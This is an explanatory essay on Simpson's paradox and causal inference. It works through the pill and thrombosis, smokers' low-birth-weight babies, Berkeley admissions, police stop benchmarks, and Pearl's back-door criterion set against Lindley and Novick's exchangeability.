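In 1976 the philosopher Germund Hesslow described a cause that can both raise and lower the risk of the same outcome. The contraceptive pill can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but it also prevents pregnancy, which is more likely to cause thrombosis. In *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?*, Gillies and Sudbury (2012) consider young women who have male partners and use no other contraception. In their account, the pill raises the risk both among the women who become pregnant and among those who don't, yet it can lower the risk for the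 group as a whole.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that 80% of the women become pregnant without the pill and 5% with it.

| Thrombosis per 10,000 women | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Not pregnant | 2 | 6 |
| Pregnant | 20 | 24 |
| All women | 16.4 | 6.9 |

The pill raises the rate by four cases per 10,000 in each row but lowers it by 9.5 in the total. The arithmetic is the same as for the kidney stones, but unlike stone size, pregnancy depends on the treatment. Adjusting for pregnancy would leave out the main way the pill protects the women who take it.

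The total effect of the pill is the difference it makes through all routes combined, here a reduction of 9.5 cases. The natural direct effect is the difference it would make if women took it but the same women became pregnant as would have without it. With 80% of the women still pregnant, the rate would rise from 16.4 to 20.4, so this effect is an increase of four cases. Preventing pregnancies then lowers the rate from 20.4 to 6.9, a reduction of 13.5, and the two parts add up to the total effect.

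As a formula,

natural direct effect = sum over the strata of (share of women in the stratum without the pill) × (risk with the pill − risk without it).

This is direct standardisation, with the women who don't take the pill as the standard population. When the dividing variable is a mediator, a standardised comparison estimates a direct effect of taking the pill, provided the women in each row are otherwise alike. That effect is real, but it isn't the pill's whole effect.

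Some people need to know the total effect, and others the direct effect. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) imagines Carla, who is likely to become pregnant and refuses the pill for fear of thrombosis. She is making a mistake, because her risk of thrombosis is higher without the pill. But if the public asked a drug company for a safer pill, the company could not reasonably reply that its product already prevents thrombosis. A better pill might remove the direct effect, and Hitchcock says that manufacturers have largely done so since Hesslow wrote.

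The total effect also depends on what people would otherwise do. If Carla would otherwise use condoms, and 15% of women relying on them became pregnant, the invented figures would give 4.7 cases per 10,000 without the pill, fewer than the 6.9 with it. The pill lowers the overall risk only if more than about 27% of the women would become pregnant without it. Advice based on a total from one setting can therefore be wrong in another, even when the direct effect is the same in both.

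### Small babies of mothers who smoke

In the pill example, splitting the figures by a consequence of the pill hides its benefit. Such a split can also make a benefit appear where none exists. Jacob Yerushalmy, a biostatistician, found that low-birth-weight babies were less likely to die if their mothers smoked. Downey, in *Causation, Collision, and Confusion*, gives Yerushalmy's figures as 114 deaths per 1,000 among smokers' small babies and 218 per 1,000 among non-smokers'. Birth defects were also about half as common among the smokers' small babies. Yerushalmy thought these findings counted against the idea that smoking harms the fetus.

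The pattern did not hold above about 3,000 grams, where smokers' babies were more likely to die. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* explains that they were also more likely to die overall. A British study, *Cigarette smoking in pregnancy* (1972), found that smoking raised the rate of late fetal and newborn deaths by 28% and lowered average birth weight by 170 grams. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for several characteristics of the mothers and their social circumstances. Women who changed their smoking habits by the end of the fourth month of pregnancy had the risk associated with their new habit, which is hard to explain if smoking itself had no effect.

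The odd result probably arises because smoking is only one cause of low birth weight, and a relatively mild one. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes an explanation by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. If a smoker has a small baby, smoking is probably the reason, but a non-smoker's small baby must have some other cause, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which can be much more dangerous.

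In the invented figures below, smoking raises the death rate among babies of every kind:

| Deaths | Mother does not smoke | Mother smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight, serious birth defect | 50 of 100 (50%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Low weight, no serious defect | 6 of 300 (2%) | 27 of 900 (3%) |
| Normal weight | 48 of 9,600 (0.5%) | 54 of 9,000 (0.6%) |
| **All low-weight babies** | 56 of 400 (14%) | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) |
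| **All babies** | 104 of 10,000 (1.04%) | 136 of 10,000 (1.36%) |

When babies are separated only by weight, the death rate among small babies is 8.2% if the mother smokes and 14% if she doesn't. The smokers' rate is lower because smoking has added 600 fairly healthy babies to their low-weight group, so the very sick ones make up a smaller share of it. Birth weight is a mediator here, because smoking may harm babies partly by making them small, but it is also a collider, because smoking and birth defects both affect it. Among small babies, those whose mothers smoke are less likely to have a defect, even though smoking has no effect on defects in this example.

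The analyst could solve the problem by dividing the small babies by defect as well, but hospital records may not include every serious condition. The invented table shows only that hidden causes could produce Yerushalmy's pattern, and researchers have not settled how much of the pattern those causes explain. The same crossover appears when researchers compare twins with single babies, or older mothers with younger ones. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* (2025) examines a version involving preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Preeclampsia endangers babies, yet its direct effect looks protective in an analysis that separates out the effect of early birth.

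Researchers who report the total can still adjust for differences that existed before the pregnancy. Smokers may be poorer or older than non-smokers, for example, and the British researchers were right to allow for that. The argument is only against adjusting for things that smoking itself changes.

### Berkeley from the other side

If an applicant's sex influences which department they apply to, then department is a mediator. The campus-wide gap of nine percentage points and the department figures can then both be right, because they measure different effects. The total effect covers every way being a woman changed an applicant's chances, including by leading her to apply to a crowded department. The natural direct effect for the women who applied is how much their chances would have differed if the committees had treated them as men, with each woman still applying to the same department.

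A charge of discrimination by the admissions committees concerns the direct effect, since it would be unfair to blame the committees for where people chose to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Judea Pearl's example of a black job candidate. Past discrimination may have kept the candidate from gaining qualifications, but judging the employer means asking whether a white candidate with the same qualifications would have had a better chance. The earlier calculation using the women's own mix of departments estimates that this direct effect was close to zero for Berkeley's six largest departments.

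A complaint about the whole system concerns the total effect. The women who were rejected were no less disappointed because their department had also rejected most of its men. The university also decides how many places each department has. If it moved half the places in English to engineering, every department could go on treating men and women alike, and the department figures would show no bias, but fewer women would get in, and only the total would show this. Anyone who studied the departments alone would be treating the allocation of places as fixed, when it is the university's choice.

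The direct effect is hard to estimate. If Kruskal was right about hidden factors, department poses the same problem as birth weight, and separating the figures by department could hide discrimination or suggest it where none exists. The total avoids this problem, but like the separate figures, it leaves out women who never applied to graduate school, perhaps because they expected a rejection.

### Police stops

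The same dispute arises over whether police stop people because of their race. Researchers often compare stop rates with a benchmark, meaning some measure of how many stops of each group they would expect without discrimination. In 2019 the sociologists Roland Neil and Christopher Winship criticised such tests with an invented city of 100,000 black and 100,000 white residents. Weinberger (2023), in *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police*, sets out their figures:

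| | Black residents | White residents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops per resident | 10,000 / 100,000 (0.10) | 5,000 / 100,000 (0.05) | 2.0 |
| Stops per offender | 10,000 / 15,000 (0.67) | 5,000 / 10,000 (0.50) | 1.33 |
| Stops per user of public spaces | 10,000 / 40,000 (0.25) | 5,000 / 20,000 (0.25) | 1.0 |

The police make the same stops in every row. In Neil and Winship's view, the police aren't discriminating if they stop people only in public places and stop a quarter of everyone they find there, regardless of race. Their test is whether police treat "similarly situated" people differently, meaning people who are alike except for race. Neil and Winship conclude that the benchmark based on offenders would wrongly suggest bias, and they deny that a researcher needs causal inference to establish discrimination.

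Weinberger agrees that benchmarks can mislead but thinks that Neil and Winship cannot say why without making causal assumptions. To call a figure biased, one must say what it was supposed to measure. If race is correlated with the use of public spaces but doesn't affect it, the right comparison is among people who use them. But race may have affected where families could get mortgages, so that black families ended up in neighbourhoods where people spend more time outdoors. The use of public space is then a mediator, and the relevant figure depends on whether choosing to make stops in public places is itself discriminatory, which can't be determined statistically. If it is, the relevant figure is the total effect, and black residents are twice as likely to be stopped. If the choice is legitimate, the relevant figure is the natural direct effect, which is zero in this city.

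In *Testing for Racial and Ethnic Discrimination in Police Stops*, Neil examined more than 700,000 stops for suspected weapons in New York between 2008 and 2012, comparing hit rates, the share of stops in which police found what they were looking for. The circumstances of the stops, especially their locations, accounted for most of the racial differences in hit rates, but Neil still found discrimination against black people and, to a lesser extent, Hispanic people. Adjusting for location makes sense if the objection is to how individual officers treat people on the same street, but it hides part of the disparity if the objection is to where the police department sends its officers.

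Police records also usually leave out people whom officers saw and ignored, and no choice between these figures can fix that gap. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2019), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, show that if officers discriminate in deciding whom to investigate, analyses of those records give biased estimates of discrimination. Suppose officers stop white people only for threatening behaviour but also stop black people for minor things. The white people they stop will have behaved worse on average, so equal use of force against both groups would hide harsher treatment of black people than of white people who behaved the same way. A total over everyone stopped has this problem too, because being stopped already depends on race.

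In American courts, the choice of figure can affect whether a defendant who alleges selective treatment gets access to the authorities' records. Under Armstrong, a 1996 Supreme Court decision, the defendant must first make a credible showing that similarly situated people of another race were treated differently. Alison Siegler and William Admussen argued in 2020 that this is close to impossible, because the police don't have to reveal how they choose whom to target. Siegler and Admussen would grant access to a defendant who shows that police target people of colour at a rate above their share of the population. Weinberger also wants a lower bar but thinks a disparity is no evidence without some assumptions about its causes. Weinberger suggests that the defence propose a causal account and that the prosecution either accept it or answer with its own, disclosing some of its criteria.

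That rule seems better for reaching a verdict than for deciding whether to look further. Judges rarely see a disparity without some assumptions about how policing works, and a two-to-one gap that the police won't explain is a reasonable ground for asking to see the records.

### When a total hides harm to every group

The obvious objection to reporting the total is that it can move in the opposite direction from every group within it. Wainer (1986), in *Minority Contributions to the Sat Score Turnaround*, found a mild version of this. After 1980, average SAT scores rose by eight points among white students and 15 among non-white students, but the overall average rose by only seven. Brookings' *When average isn't good enough* describes later test results in which each ethnic group improved but the total fell. Between 1992 and 2012, the white share of students dropped from 75% to 57%, while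 the share of Hispanic students, who had lower average scores, rose from 7% to 22%.

The objection holds in these cases. Teachers can turn a B student into an A student by grading more generously, but they can't change a student's race or ethnicity. The mix of students changed for reasons unrelated to how well schools taught, so anyone who judged the schools by the total would blame them for that change.

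Pearl's causal sure-thing principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, helps tell such cases apart. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every group and doesn't change the groups' shares of the population, it must make the outcome more likely overall. So when a treatment can't move people between groups but the total contradicts every group, as with the kidney stones, something other than the treatment must be responsible for the contradiction.

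When the treatment moves people between groups, the total can be better even though every group is worse, possibly without anyone being harmed on balance. In the invented pill figures, the risk is higher with the pill in both rows, but a woman who avoids pregnancy by taking it goes from a risk of 20 per 10,000 to a risk of six. The separate rows make the pill look worse than it is because neither includes the effect of her move from one row to the other.

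Even then, a favorable total can hide harm to people whom doctors could identify in advance. The pill gives no protection to a woman who cannot become pregnant, and it triples her risk, from two to six. The solution is to divide women by fertility instead of pregnancy, because the pill affected who became pregnant but not who was fertile.

Pay is harder to classify. Hern reported in the *New Statesman* that the median weekly wage in the United States had risen by 0.9% since 2000 after inflation, although it had fallen by 7.9% for high-school dropouts, 4.7% for high-school graduates, 7.6% for people with some college education and 1.2% for people with degrees. More workers had moved into the better-paid groups. If the extra education raised their pay, the total should include that gain. But the total hides the loss of a worker who left school at 18 and whose pay fell. The group figures may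 exaggerate such losses. If the best-paid people without degrees are the ones who go on to get them, the averages for people with and without degrees can both fall, as happened with school grades. Following the same workers over time would show how much their pay actually fell.

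## The case for letting causal assumptions decide

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that the choice between the separate figures and the total depends on which variables influence which. In his view, neither is right by default, and no calculation on the counts can show which to use. Once someone has stated the influences, he argues, the right figure follows by rule and the paradox is "resolved".

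The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick had shown in 1981 that the same data can call for different tables, depending on the story behind them. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, makes the point with recovery figures for 80 patients:

| | Took the drug | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

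Suppose group 1 is men and group 2 is women. Men recover more often with or without the drug, and they were more likely to take it, so the pooled figures make the drug look better than it is. The separate figures correctly show that the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 10 points.

Now suppose group 1 had normal blood pressure after treatment and group 2 had low blood pressure. The drug helps people partly by bringing their blood pressure to normal, and comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure leaves that benefit out. The pooled figure is therefore the right one, and the drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points.

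Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011), in *The Simpson's paradox unraveled*, apply the same reasoning to Simpson's own article. In Simpson's medical example, sex is a common cause of treatment and survival. In his example of the baby and the playing cards, dirt is a collider, influenced by both a card's colour and its type.

### Seeing and doing

Pearl's argument depends on the distinction between observing that someone took a drug and giving it to them. P(recovery | drug) is the recovery rate among people who took the drug. P(recovery | do(drug)) is what the recovery rate would be if everyone were given the drug.

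In the version with men and women, 45% of all the patients recovered. A doctor who learns only that a patient took the drug is right to raise the patient's predicted chance of recovery to 50%, because the patient is probably a man. But giving a patient the drug doesn't make the patient any more likely to be a man, so the doctor can't expect the same improvement from prescribing it.

Pearl represents these assumptions with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. An intervention sets the treatment regardless of what would normally determine it, as a coin toss does in a randomised trial. Pearl represents an intervention by deleting every arrow that points to the treatment.

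### The back-door criterion

Without a trial, an analyst has to infer the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened. Here *X* is the treatment, *Y* is the outcome and *Z* is the variable or variables to adjust for. A path is any chain of arrows connecting *X* and *Y*, whichever way the arrows point. A path whose arrows all point from *X* towards *Y* carries part of the treatment's effect. A path with an arrow pointing into *X* is a back-door path, and any association it carries is not an effect of the treatment.

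Adjusting for *Z* gives the effect of *X* on *Y* if two conditions hold:

1. *X* does not influence anything in *Z*, either directly or through other variables.
2. *Z* blocks every back-door path between *X* and *Y*.

An analyst can block a path by adjusting for a common cause or an intermediate variable on it. But a path through a collider is already blocked, and adjusting for the collider, or for anything it influences, opens the path.

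If *Z* meets both conditions, the adjustment formula gives the effect:

P(*Y* = *y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = sum over all *z* of P(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*, *Z* = *z*) × P(*Z* = *z*).

Here *x* is a particular treatment, *y* a particular outcome and *z* one of the strata. The first term on the right is the rate of outcome *y* among people in stratum *z* who had treatment *x*. The second is that stratum's share of everyone in the data. A pooled rate is the same sum, except that it weights each stratum by its share of the people who had treatment *x*. The formula is therefore direct standardisation with all the cases combined as the standard mix, and the result can be read as an effect when the stratifying variable meets the back-door criterion.

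For the kidney stones, *X* is the operation, *Y* is success and *Z* is stone size. The simplest diagram has arrows from size to operation, from size to success and from operation to success. The only back-door path is operation ← size → success. The operation doesn't affect size, and adjusting for size blocks the path, so size meets both conditions. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones:

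- Open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 83.3%
- Keyhole surgery: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 77.9%

Open surgery comes out ahead by about five points. By coincidence, these are nearly the pooled rates with the two operations swapped.

An analyst can sometimes estimate a causal effect even when the back-door criterion fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simpson's Paradox* mention Pearl's front-door criterion, which covers some cases where the analyst cannot block every back-door path.

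### Two diagrams for one table

The two stories about the 80 patients correspond to two diagrams that differ in shape only in the direction of one arrow. In both, the drug and a third variable each have an arrow to recovery. In the confounder diagram, the third variable is sex, which also has an arrow to the drug. In the mediator diagram, the third variable is blood pressure, and the arrow goes from the drug to blood pressure.

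No quantity of data of this kind can show which way that arrow points. The probability of any combination of *x*, *y* and *z* can be written in either order:

P(*z*) × P(*x* | *z*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*) = P(*x*) × P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The left side follows the confounder diagram. Half the patients are men, 75% of the men take the drug, and 60% of those recover, which gives 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 22.5% of all patients. The right side follows the mediator diagram. Half the patients take the drug, 75% of those end up with normal blood pressure, and 60% of those recover, which is again 22.5%, or 18 of 80. The other seven combinations also match, and would still match with a million patients.

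The two diagrams give opposite effects. Under the confounder diagram, the adjustment formula gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% recovery with the drug and 50% without it. Under the mediator diagram, there is no back-door path to block, so the pooled rates of 50% with the drug and 40% without it need no adjustment.

A randomised trial could distinguish between the diagrams. Assigning patients by coin toss would balance men and women between the groups, so patients on the drug would do worse if the third variable is sex, and better if it is blood pressure. Knowing how the data were collected can also help. Christensen (2014), in *Comment*, points out that every group size in the table is a multiple of 10, which suggests that the researchers fixed the sizes in advance. That is easy to do with men and women but not with blood pressure measured after treatment.

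### The sure-thing principle

Pearl also uses causal assumptions to explain why a reversal seems impossible. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle and said he knew of no other principle of its kind that people accepted so readily.

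In 1972 Colin Blyth described a guessing game that seems to violate Savage's sure-thing principle. In a version using the kidney records, a gambler chooses whether to draw records at random until one shows open surgery or until one shows keyhole surgery, and wins a dollar if that patient's operation succeeded. A gambler who knew the size of the stone would choose open surgery, whether the stone was small or large. But a gambler who knows nothing about the stone should choose keyhole surgery, which has the higher pooled success rate. In *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016), Pearl reports Blyth's recollection that the game worried Savage at first, but that Savage later denied it was a counterexample.

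The principle fails here because choosing a type of operation changes the likely size of the stone. Small stones account for 25% of the open surgery records and 77% of the keyhole surgery records.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a simpler counterexample in 1982. In it, the election is for mayor, and buying the property helps the Democrat, who the businessman thinks would be a disaster. In a version with invented figures, the property brings a profit of $10,000 whoever wins, a Democratic mayor would cost him $100,000, and buying raises the Democrat's chances by 20 percentage points. Once the result is known, buying gains him $10,000 either way, but buying before the election loses him $10,000 on average.

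Jeffrey's solution was to apply the sure-thing principle only when the possible states of the world are statistically independent of the choice. Pearl calls this "overkill", because it would rule out any study in which some kinds of patient are more likely to seek a treatment, such as the kidney study. Pearl requires only that the choice doesn't cause a change in the states. This gives the causal sure-thing principle, under which an action that helps every group also helps overall, as long as it doesn't change each group's share of the population.

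The proof is short. Let *A* be the action, *E* the outcome and *c* one of the groups. By assumption, the share P(*c*) is the same whether or not someone takes the action, so

P(*E* | do(*A*)) − P(*E* | do(not *A*)) = sum over all *c* of P(*c*) × [P(*E* | do(*A*), *c*) − P(*E* | do(not *A*), *c*)].

Every bracketed term is positive, so the total is too. The principle applies to a surgeon who chooses open surgery for the next patient, because that choice doesn't change the patient's stone, but it doesn't apply to Blyth's gambler.

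A drug therefore cannot be bad for men, bad for women and good for people in general unless it changes the proportions of men and women. Pearl thinks people know this, and that a reversal shocks them because they read the percentages as effects.

Breaking the condition on the groups' shares can produce odd results even when nobody's outcome changes. If doctors get better at detecting a disease, they move people with mild cases from the healthy group to the sick group. Average survival can then rise in both groups although no one lives longer. Doctors call this stage migration, and it works like the more generous school grades in the SAT example, but in reverse.

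### Adjusting for more variables

If adjusting for one variable can reverse a comparison, adjusting for another can reverse it back. The table below keeps the real kidney-stone totals for each size and operation but divides them by an invented variable, whether the stone was soft or hard:

| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small, soft | 77 of 80 (96%) | 148 of 150 (99%) |
| Small, hard | 4 of 7 (57%) | 86 of 120 (72%) |
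| Large, soft | 164 of 200 (82%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Large, hard | 28 of 63 (44%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

Keyhole surgery now does better in all four rows, and adjusting for both size and hardness puts it ahead, 83% to 76%. There is no evidence that the real stones were like this, but the published counts don't rule it out.

Pearl describes a diagram in which this can happen five times in a row. Before any adjustment, the only open back-door path is *X* ← *Z*₁ → *Z*₃ → *Y*, so adjusting for *Z*₁ gives the right answer. *Z*₂ is a collider, influenced by *Z*₃ and by a hidden cause of the treatment. Adjusting for *Z*₂ as well opens the path *X* ← hidden cause → *Z*₂ ← *Z*₃ → *Y* and makes the answer wrong. Adding *Z*₃ blocks that path and corrects the answer. Adding *Z*₄ makes it wrong again, and adding *Z*₅ corrects it. With suitable numbers, the sign changes at every step, so an analyst who adjusts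 for the first four variables does worse than one who adjusts only for *Z*₁.

Simpson's own playing-card example is a problem for anyone whose rule is to adjust for everything available. Keli Liu and Xiao-Li Meng wrote in 2014 that when Simpson's paradox appears, adjusting for too little is more likely to cause serious bias than adjusting for too much. In a 2016 post on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, Pearl answers that adjusting for more makes the bias worse in the playing-card example.

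A more cautious rule is to adjust only for what was settled before treatment. This avoids mediators, but Pearl shows that it can still fail. Suppose that respect for rules makes people less likely to smoke and more likely to wear a seat belt. Suppose also that worry about health makes them more likely to wear a seat belt and to avoid other risks to their lungs. Seat-belt use is then a collider on the path smoking ← respect for rules → seat belt ← worry about health → lung disease. Adjusting for it opens that path, which was otherwise blocked, even if the seat-belt habit came before the smoking.

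Statisticians disagree about what to do with such variables. Pearl has argued that a researcher who wants smoking's average effect in a whole population need not analyse seat-belt users and non-users separately. The blog post *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference* supports the statistician Donald Rubin's position over Pearl's.

The cautious rule may still be a good default, because this kind of bias is often small. Suppose that smoking has no effect, the relationships are linear, and each of the four arrows in the seat-belt diagram stands for a correlation of 0.3 in size. Adjusting for seat belts then creates a false correlation of about 0.008 between smoking and lung disease. Failing to adjust for a confounder with two arrows of the same strength leaves a false correlation of 0.09, about 11 times as large. A researcher who can't tell which kind of variable they have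 would usually risk less bias by adjusting for it.

After an analyst adjusts for one variable, adjusting for another could still reverse the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a 2017 book by Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf, says that repeated reversals make it hard to know when to adopt a promising policy that nobody has tested in an experiment.

### Who draws the diagram

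Pearl suggests testing the back-door criterion with a game. A challenger invents a causal story, simulates data that show a reversal, and tells an analyst the story but not the numbers. The analyst draws the causal diagram and says whether the pooled or the separate figures are right, and the challenger checks the answer by simulating a randomised trial. Pearl says that an analyst who follows the criterion will be right every time. But the analyst in the game is told the true story, whereas someone working with real data has to supply it. In an earlier paper, Pearl describes the diagram as representing "the investigator's understanding" of the main causal influences.

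A presenter who can choose the diagram may therefore be able to choose the result. In the table of 80 patients, reversing one arrow changes a 10-point harm into a 10-point benefit. This freedom varies a lot between cases. Nobody could seriously draw an arrow from a drug to a patient's sex, but a presenter could argue for several different diagrams of the Berkeley admissions.

Still, a diagram is easier to challenge than an unexplained choice of figure. If the diagram shows a drug changing blood pressure, a doctor can look for evidence of that effect, but a presenter who prints only the total gives the doctor little to check. *Communicating causality* recommends diagrams partly because they help researchers argue about a particular study's conclusions.

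Omissions from a diagram are harder to challenge, because readers may not think of them. The kidney-stone diagram, for example, has no arrow for the date of the operation. If Julious and Mullee were right about the dates, the open operations all came before the keyhole ones, and date may open a back-door path that stone size doesn't block. The adjustment formula can't correct for date either, because it requires the success rate of both operations in each period, and each period had only one type of operation.

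We can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain open surgery's lead, which is 5.4 points after adjustment for stone size. A factor that raised the chance of success by 30 points for both operations would account for the whole lead if, among patients with stones of the same size, it were 18 percentage points more common in those who had open surgery. That is a large imbalance, but the two groups differed in their share of small stones by more than 50 points. The 83% and 78% are therefore good estimates of the operations' effects only if stone size was the main difference between the patients, and the data can't confirm that.

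### A common cause that nobody has measured

In *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024) try to settle the choice with a weaker assumption. They doubt that Pearl's standard diagrams fit the examples they are used to explain. In Lindley and Novick's plant example, colour is supposed to affect height, but it is more natural to think that a plant's genes affect both. They also question whether sex must influence either the choice of treatment or recovery. This objection is less convincing, because it is hard to think of anything that could influence both a patient's sex and their treatment, apart from how patients entered the study.

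They propose assuming a common cause, *C*, which may be unobserved. Once *C* is known, the dividing variable gives no further information about treatment or outcome. The right comparison is then made separately for each value of *C*. They prove that if treatment, outcome, dividing variable and *C* each have only two possible values, this comparison always favours the same side as the separate figures, so the analyst doesn't need to know what *C* is.

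The kidney stones can show why. For each stone size, list the shares of patients in the four combinations of operation and result. Each list must be a blend of the corresponding lists for the two values of *C*. The four lists therefore lie on a straight line, with the lists for *C* at or beyond the ends of the stretch between small and large stones. Now define

*D* = (open successes × keyhole failures) − (open failures × keyhole successes),

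using the shares in a list. *D* is positive when open surgery has the higher success rate, and along the line it follows a quadratic curve. It is positive for small stones and for large ones but negative for the total, which lies between them. The curve must therefore be U-shaped, dipping below zero only between the two sizes, so it is positive at both values of *C*.

The proof depends on *C* having two values. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan show that with three or more, the answer can agree with either the pooled or the separate figures. Real causes often have more than two values. "Small" and "large", for example, are a rough summary of stones that differ in width, number and position. The invented table of soft and hard stones is a counterexample in which *C* is the combination of size and hardness, so it has four values. Once *C* is known, size adds no information, and keyhole surgery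 does better in every row. An analyst using the theorem still has to defend the assumption that *C*, which nobody has observed, has only two values.

### When one figure is not enough

In 2014 Timothy Armistead criticised Pearl in *The American Statistician* for dismissing the separate figures too quickly when the dividing variable isn't a cause of the treatment. Armistead argued that researchers can still learn something important from such a variable about the treatment or how the study was done. In some cases both the pooled and separate figures are useful, and in others neither can be trusted.

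The blood-pressure version of Pearl's table supports part of this. The total shows that the drug helps, but the rows suggest that it also does some harm unrelated to blood pressure, since patients with the same blood pressure did 10 points worse on the drug. That would be useful to anyone developing a better drug, provided that nothing else differed between the patients in each row. Christensen agrees with Armistead that these relationships can be of interest, and adds that an untreated patient who turns out to have low blood pressure might do well to switch to the drug.

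Pearl's article in the same issue addresses the narrower question of which figure gives the effect of the treatment. Adjusting for blood pressure gives that effect the wrong sign, however informative the rows are. Pearl also accepts that both tables can be wrong, which happens when the dividing variable fails to block some back-door path. Armistead is right that readers can learn from both sets of figures, but that doesn't mean both estimate the same effect.

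The philosopher S. Memetea raised a more difficult objection in a 2015 thesis. In cases like the contraceptive pill, the direct effect and the total effect have opposite signs, and Memetea argued that the paradox isn't fully resolved until the analyst has some basis for choosing which one to estimate. Pearl replied in the 2016 blog post that these cases involve no paradox. Smallpox inoculation killed some people but reduced deaths overall, and nobody finds that surprising. Investigators only have to decide which effect they want to know about.

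Pearl thought it would be a "tall order" to put everything relevant to that decision into the causal model, including the investigator's aims, the available alternatives and any legal restrictions. Pearl suggested this might be a goal for artificial intelligence researchers who want to build an automated scientist. In the meantime, the paradox could count as resolved except for "the ability of investigators to define their research problems". That exception is substantial, because a drug company and a woman choosing a contraceptive could agree on every arrow in the diagram and still need different figures.

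## The case that the right level depends on the purpose

People use figures for more than estimating effects. A hospital manager may want to forecast how many patients will recover, and a health ministry may want to describe who is in its wards. Several statisticians and philosophers argue that no causal rule can determine the right aggregation level for every such use, because some involve no causal question. They would choose between pooled and separate figures according to the figure's purpose.

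### The next patient and the next plant

Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, treated inference as a step from the cases already observed to a new one. The right aggregation level then depends on which of the old cases the new one resembles. They told two stories about one set of counts, the same counts that Pearl later used for the 80 patients:

| | Drug / white variety | No drug / black variety |
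|---|---|---|
| Men / tall plants | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women / short plants | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The figures are recoveries in the medical story and high-yield plants in the farming story. A doctor should use the separate figures for men and women and withhold the drug from a new patient of either sex. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay report Lindley and Novick's guess that the reversal may have arisen because the doctor in the study distrusted the drug and was reluctant to give it to women, who recovered less often. A farmer should use the pooled figures and plant the white variety. It does worse than the black variety among both tall and short plants, but more of it grows tall, and tall plants yield more.

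Lindley and Novick explained the difference with exchangeability, an idea they took from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, defines it for cases that either succeed or fail. Cases are exchangeable for a person if the probability that person gives to any pattern of *r* successes in *n* cases depends only on *r* and *n*, not on which cases succeeded. A new case is exchangeable with the old ones if this still holds when the new case is included.

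Let *p*(*r*, *n*) be the probability of one such pattern. After *r* successes in *n* cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is

*p*(*r* + 1, *n* + 1) / *p*(*r*, *n*).

De Finetti proved that a person who judges a long series of cases exchangeable must treat them like tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. If every bias seems equally likely beforehand, the next patient's chance of recovery is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* of *n* patients have recovered. A new male patient who is exchangeable with the men in the table then has a 19/32 (59%) chance of recovery with the drug and an 8/12 (67%) chance without it. Background knowledge can change the answer a lot. Lindley would put the chance of another boy at only a little over 51% after 20 boys in a row at a maternity unit, but would be nearly certain that a drawing pin would land point up again after it had done so 20 times.

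A new patient of unknown sex is not exchangeable with the 40 patients who took the drug, because 30 of those were men. Lindley shows why with a formula. Let *a* be each sex's share of all patients, *b* the share of that sex who took the drug in the study, and *g* their recovery rate on it. The recovery rate among the study's drug takers is

sum of (*a* × *b* × *g*) / sum of (*a* × *b*) = (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 50%.

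For a new patient whose treatment does not depend on sex, *b* drops out, and the chance of recovery with the drug is the sum of *a* × *g*, or 40%. This sum is Pearl's adjustment formula, although Lindley reached it without a causal diagram.

### Does exchangeability depend on causal knowledge?

Lindley thought it an advantage that exchangeability does not refer to causes. Judgements of exchangeability are personal, and two people may disagree until further experiments lead them to agree. He considered causation itself "a personal matter, not an objective fact", and suggested that people who doubted that smoking causes lung cancer had not felt able to make the necessary judgements of exchangeability. Pearl's diagrams, by contrast, represent claims about the world that are either true or false.

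Pearl replies that causal considerations guided Lindley and Novick. In their medical story the drug cannot change the patient's sex, but in their farming story the variety does affect the plant's height. Lindley and Novick had considered writing in terms of causation but decided against it because the concept did not "seem to be well-defined". Pearl says that Lindley later regretted this, and that statisticians of the time had no notation for even the simple fact that a treatment does not affect gender.

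This criticism is hard to avoid when someone is choosing an action. The 40% figure for the new patient depends on the assumption that the chance of the patient being a man stays at one half whatever the doctor prescribes. The advice to the farmer depends on the assumption that choosing white seed instead of black raises the chance of a tall plant from 25% to 75%. The percentages are the same in both stories, so the reason for treating the stories differently must come from something else, most naturally from knowing what affects what.

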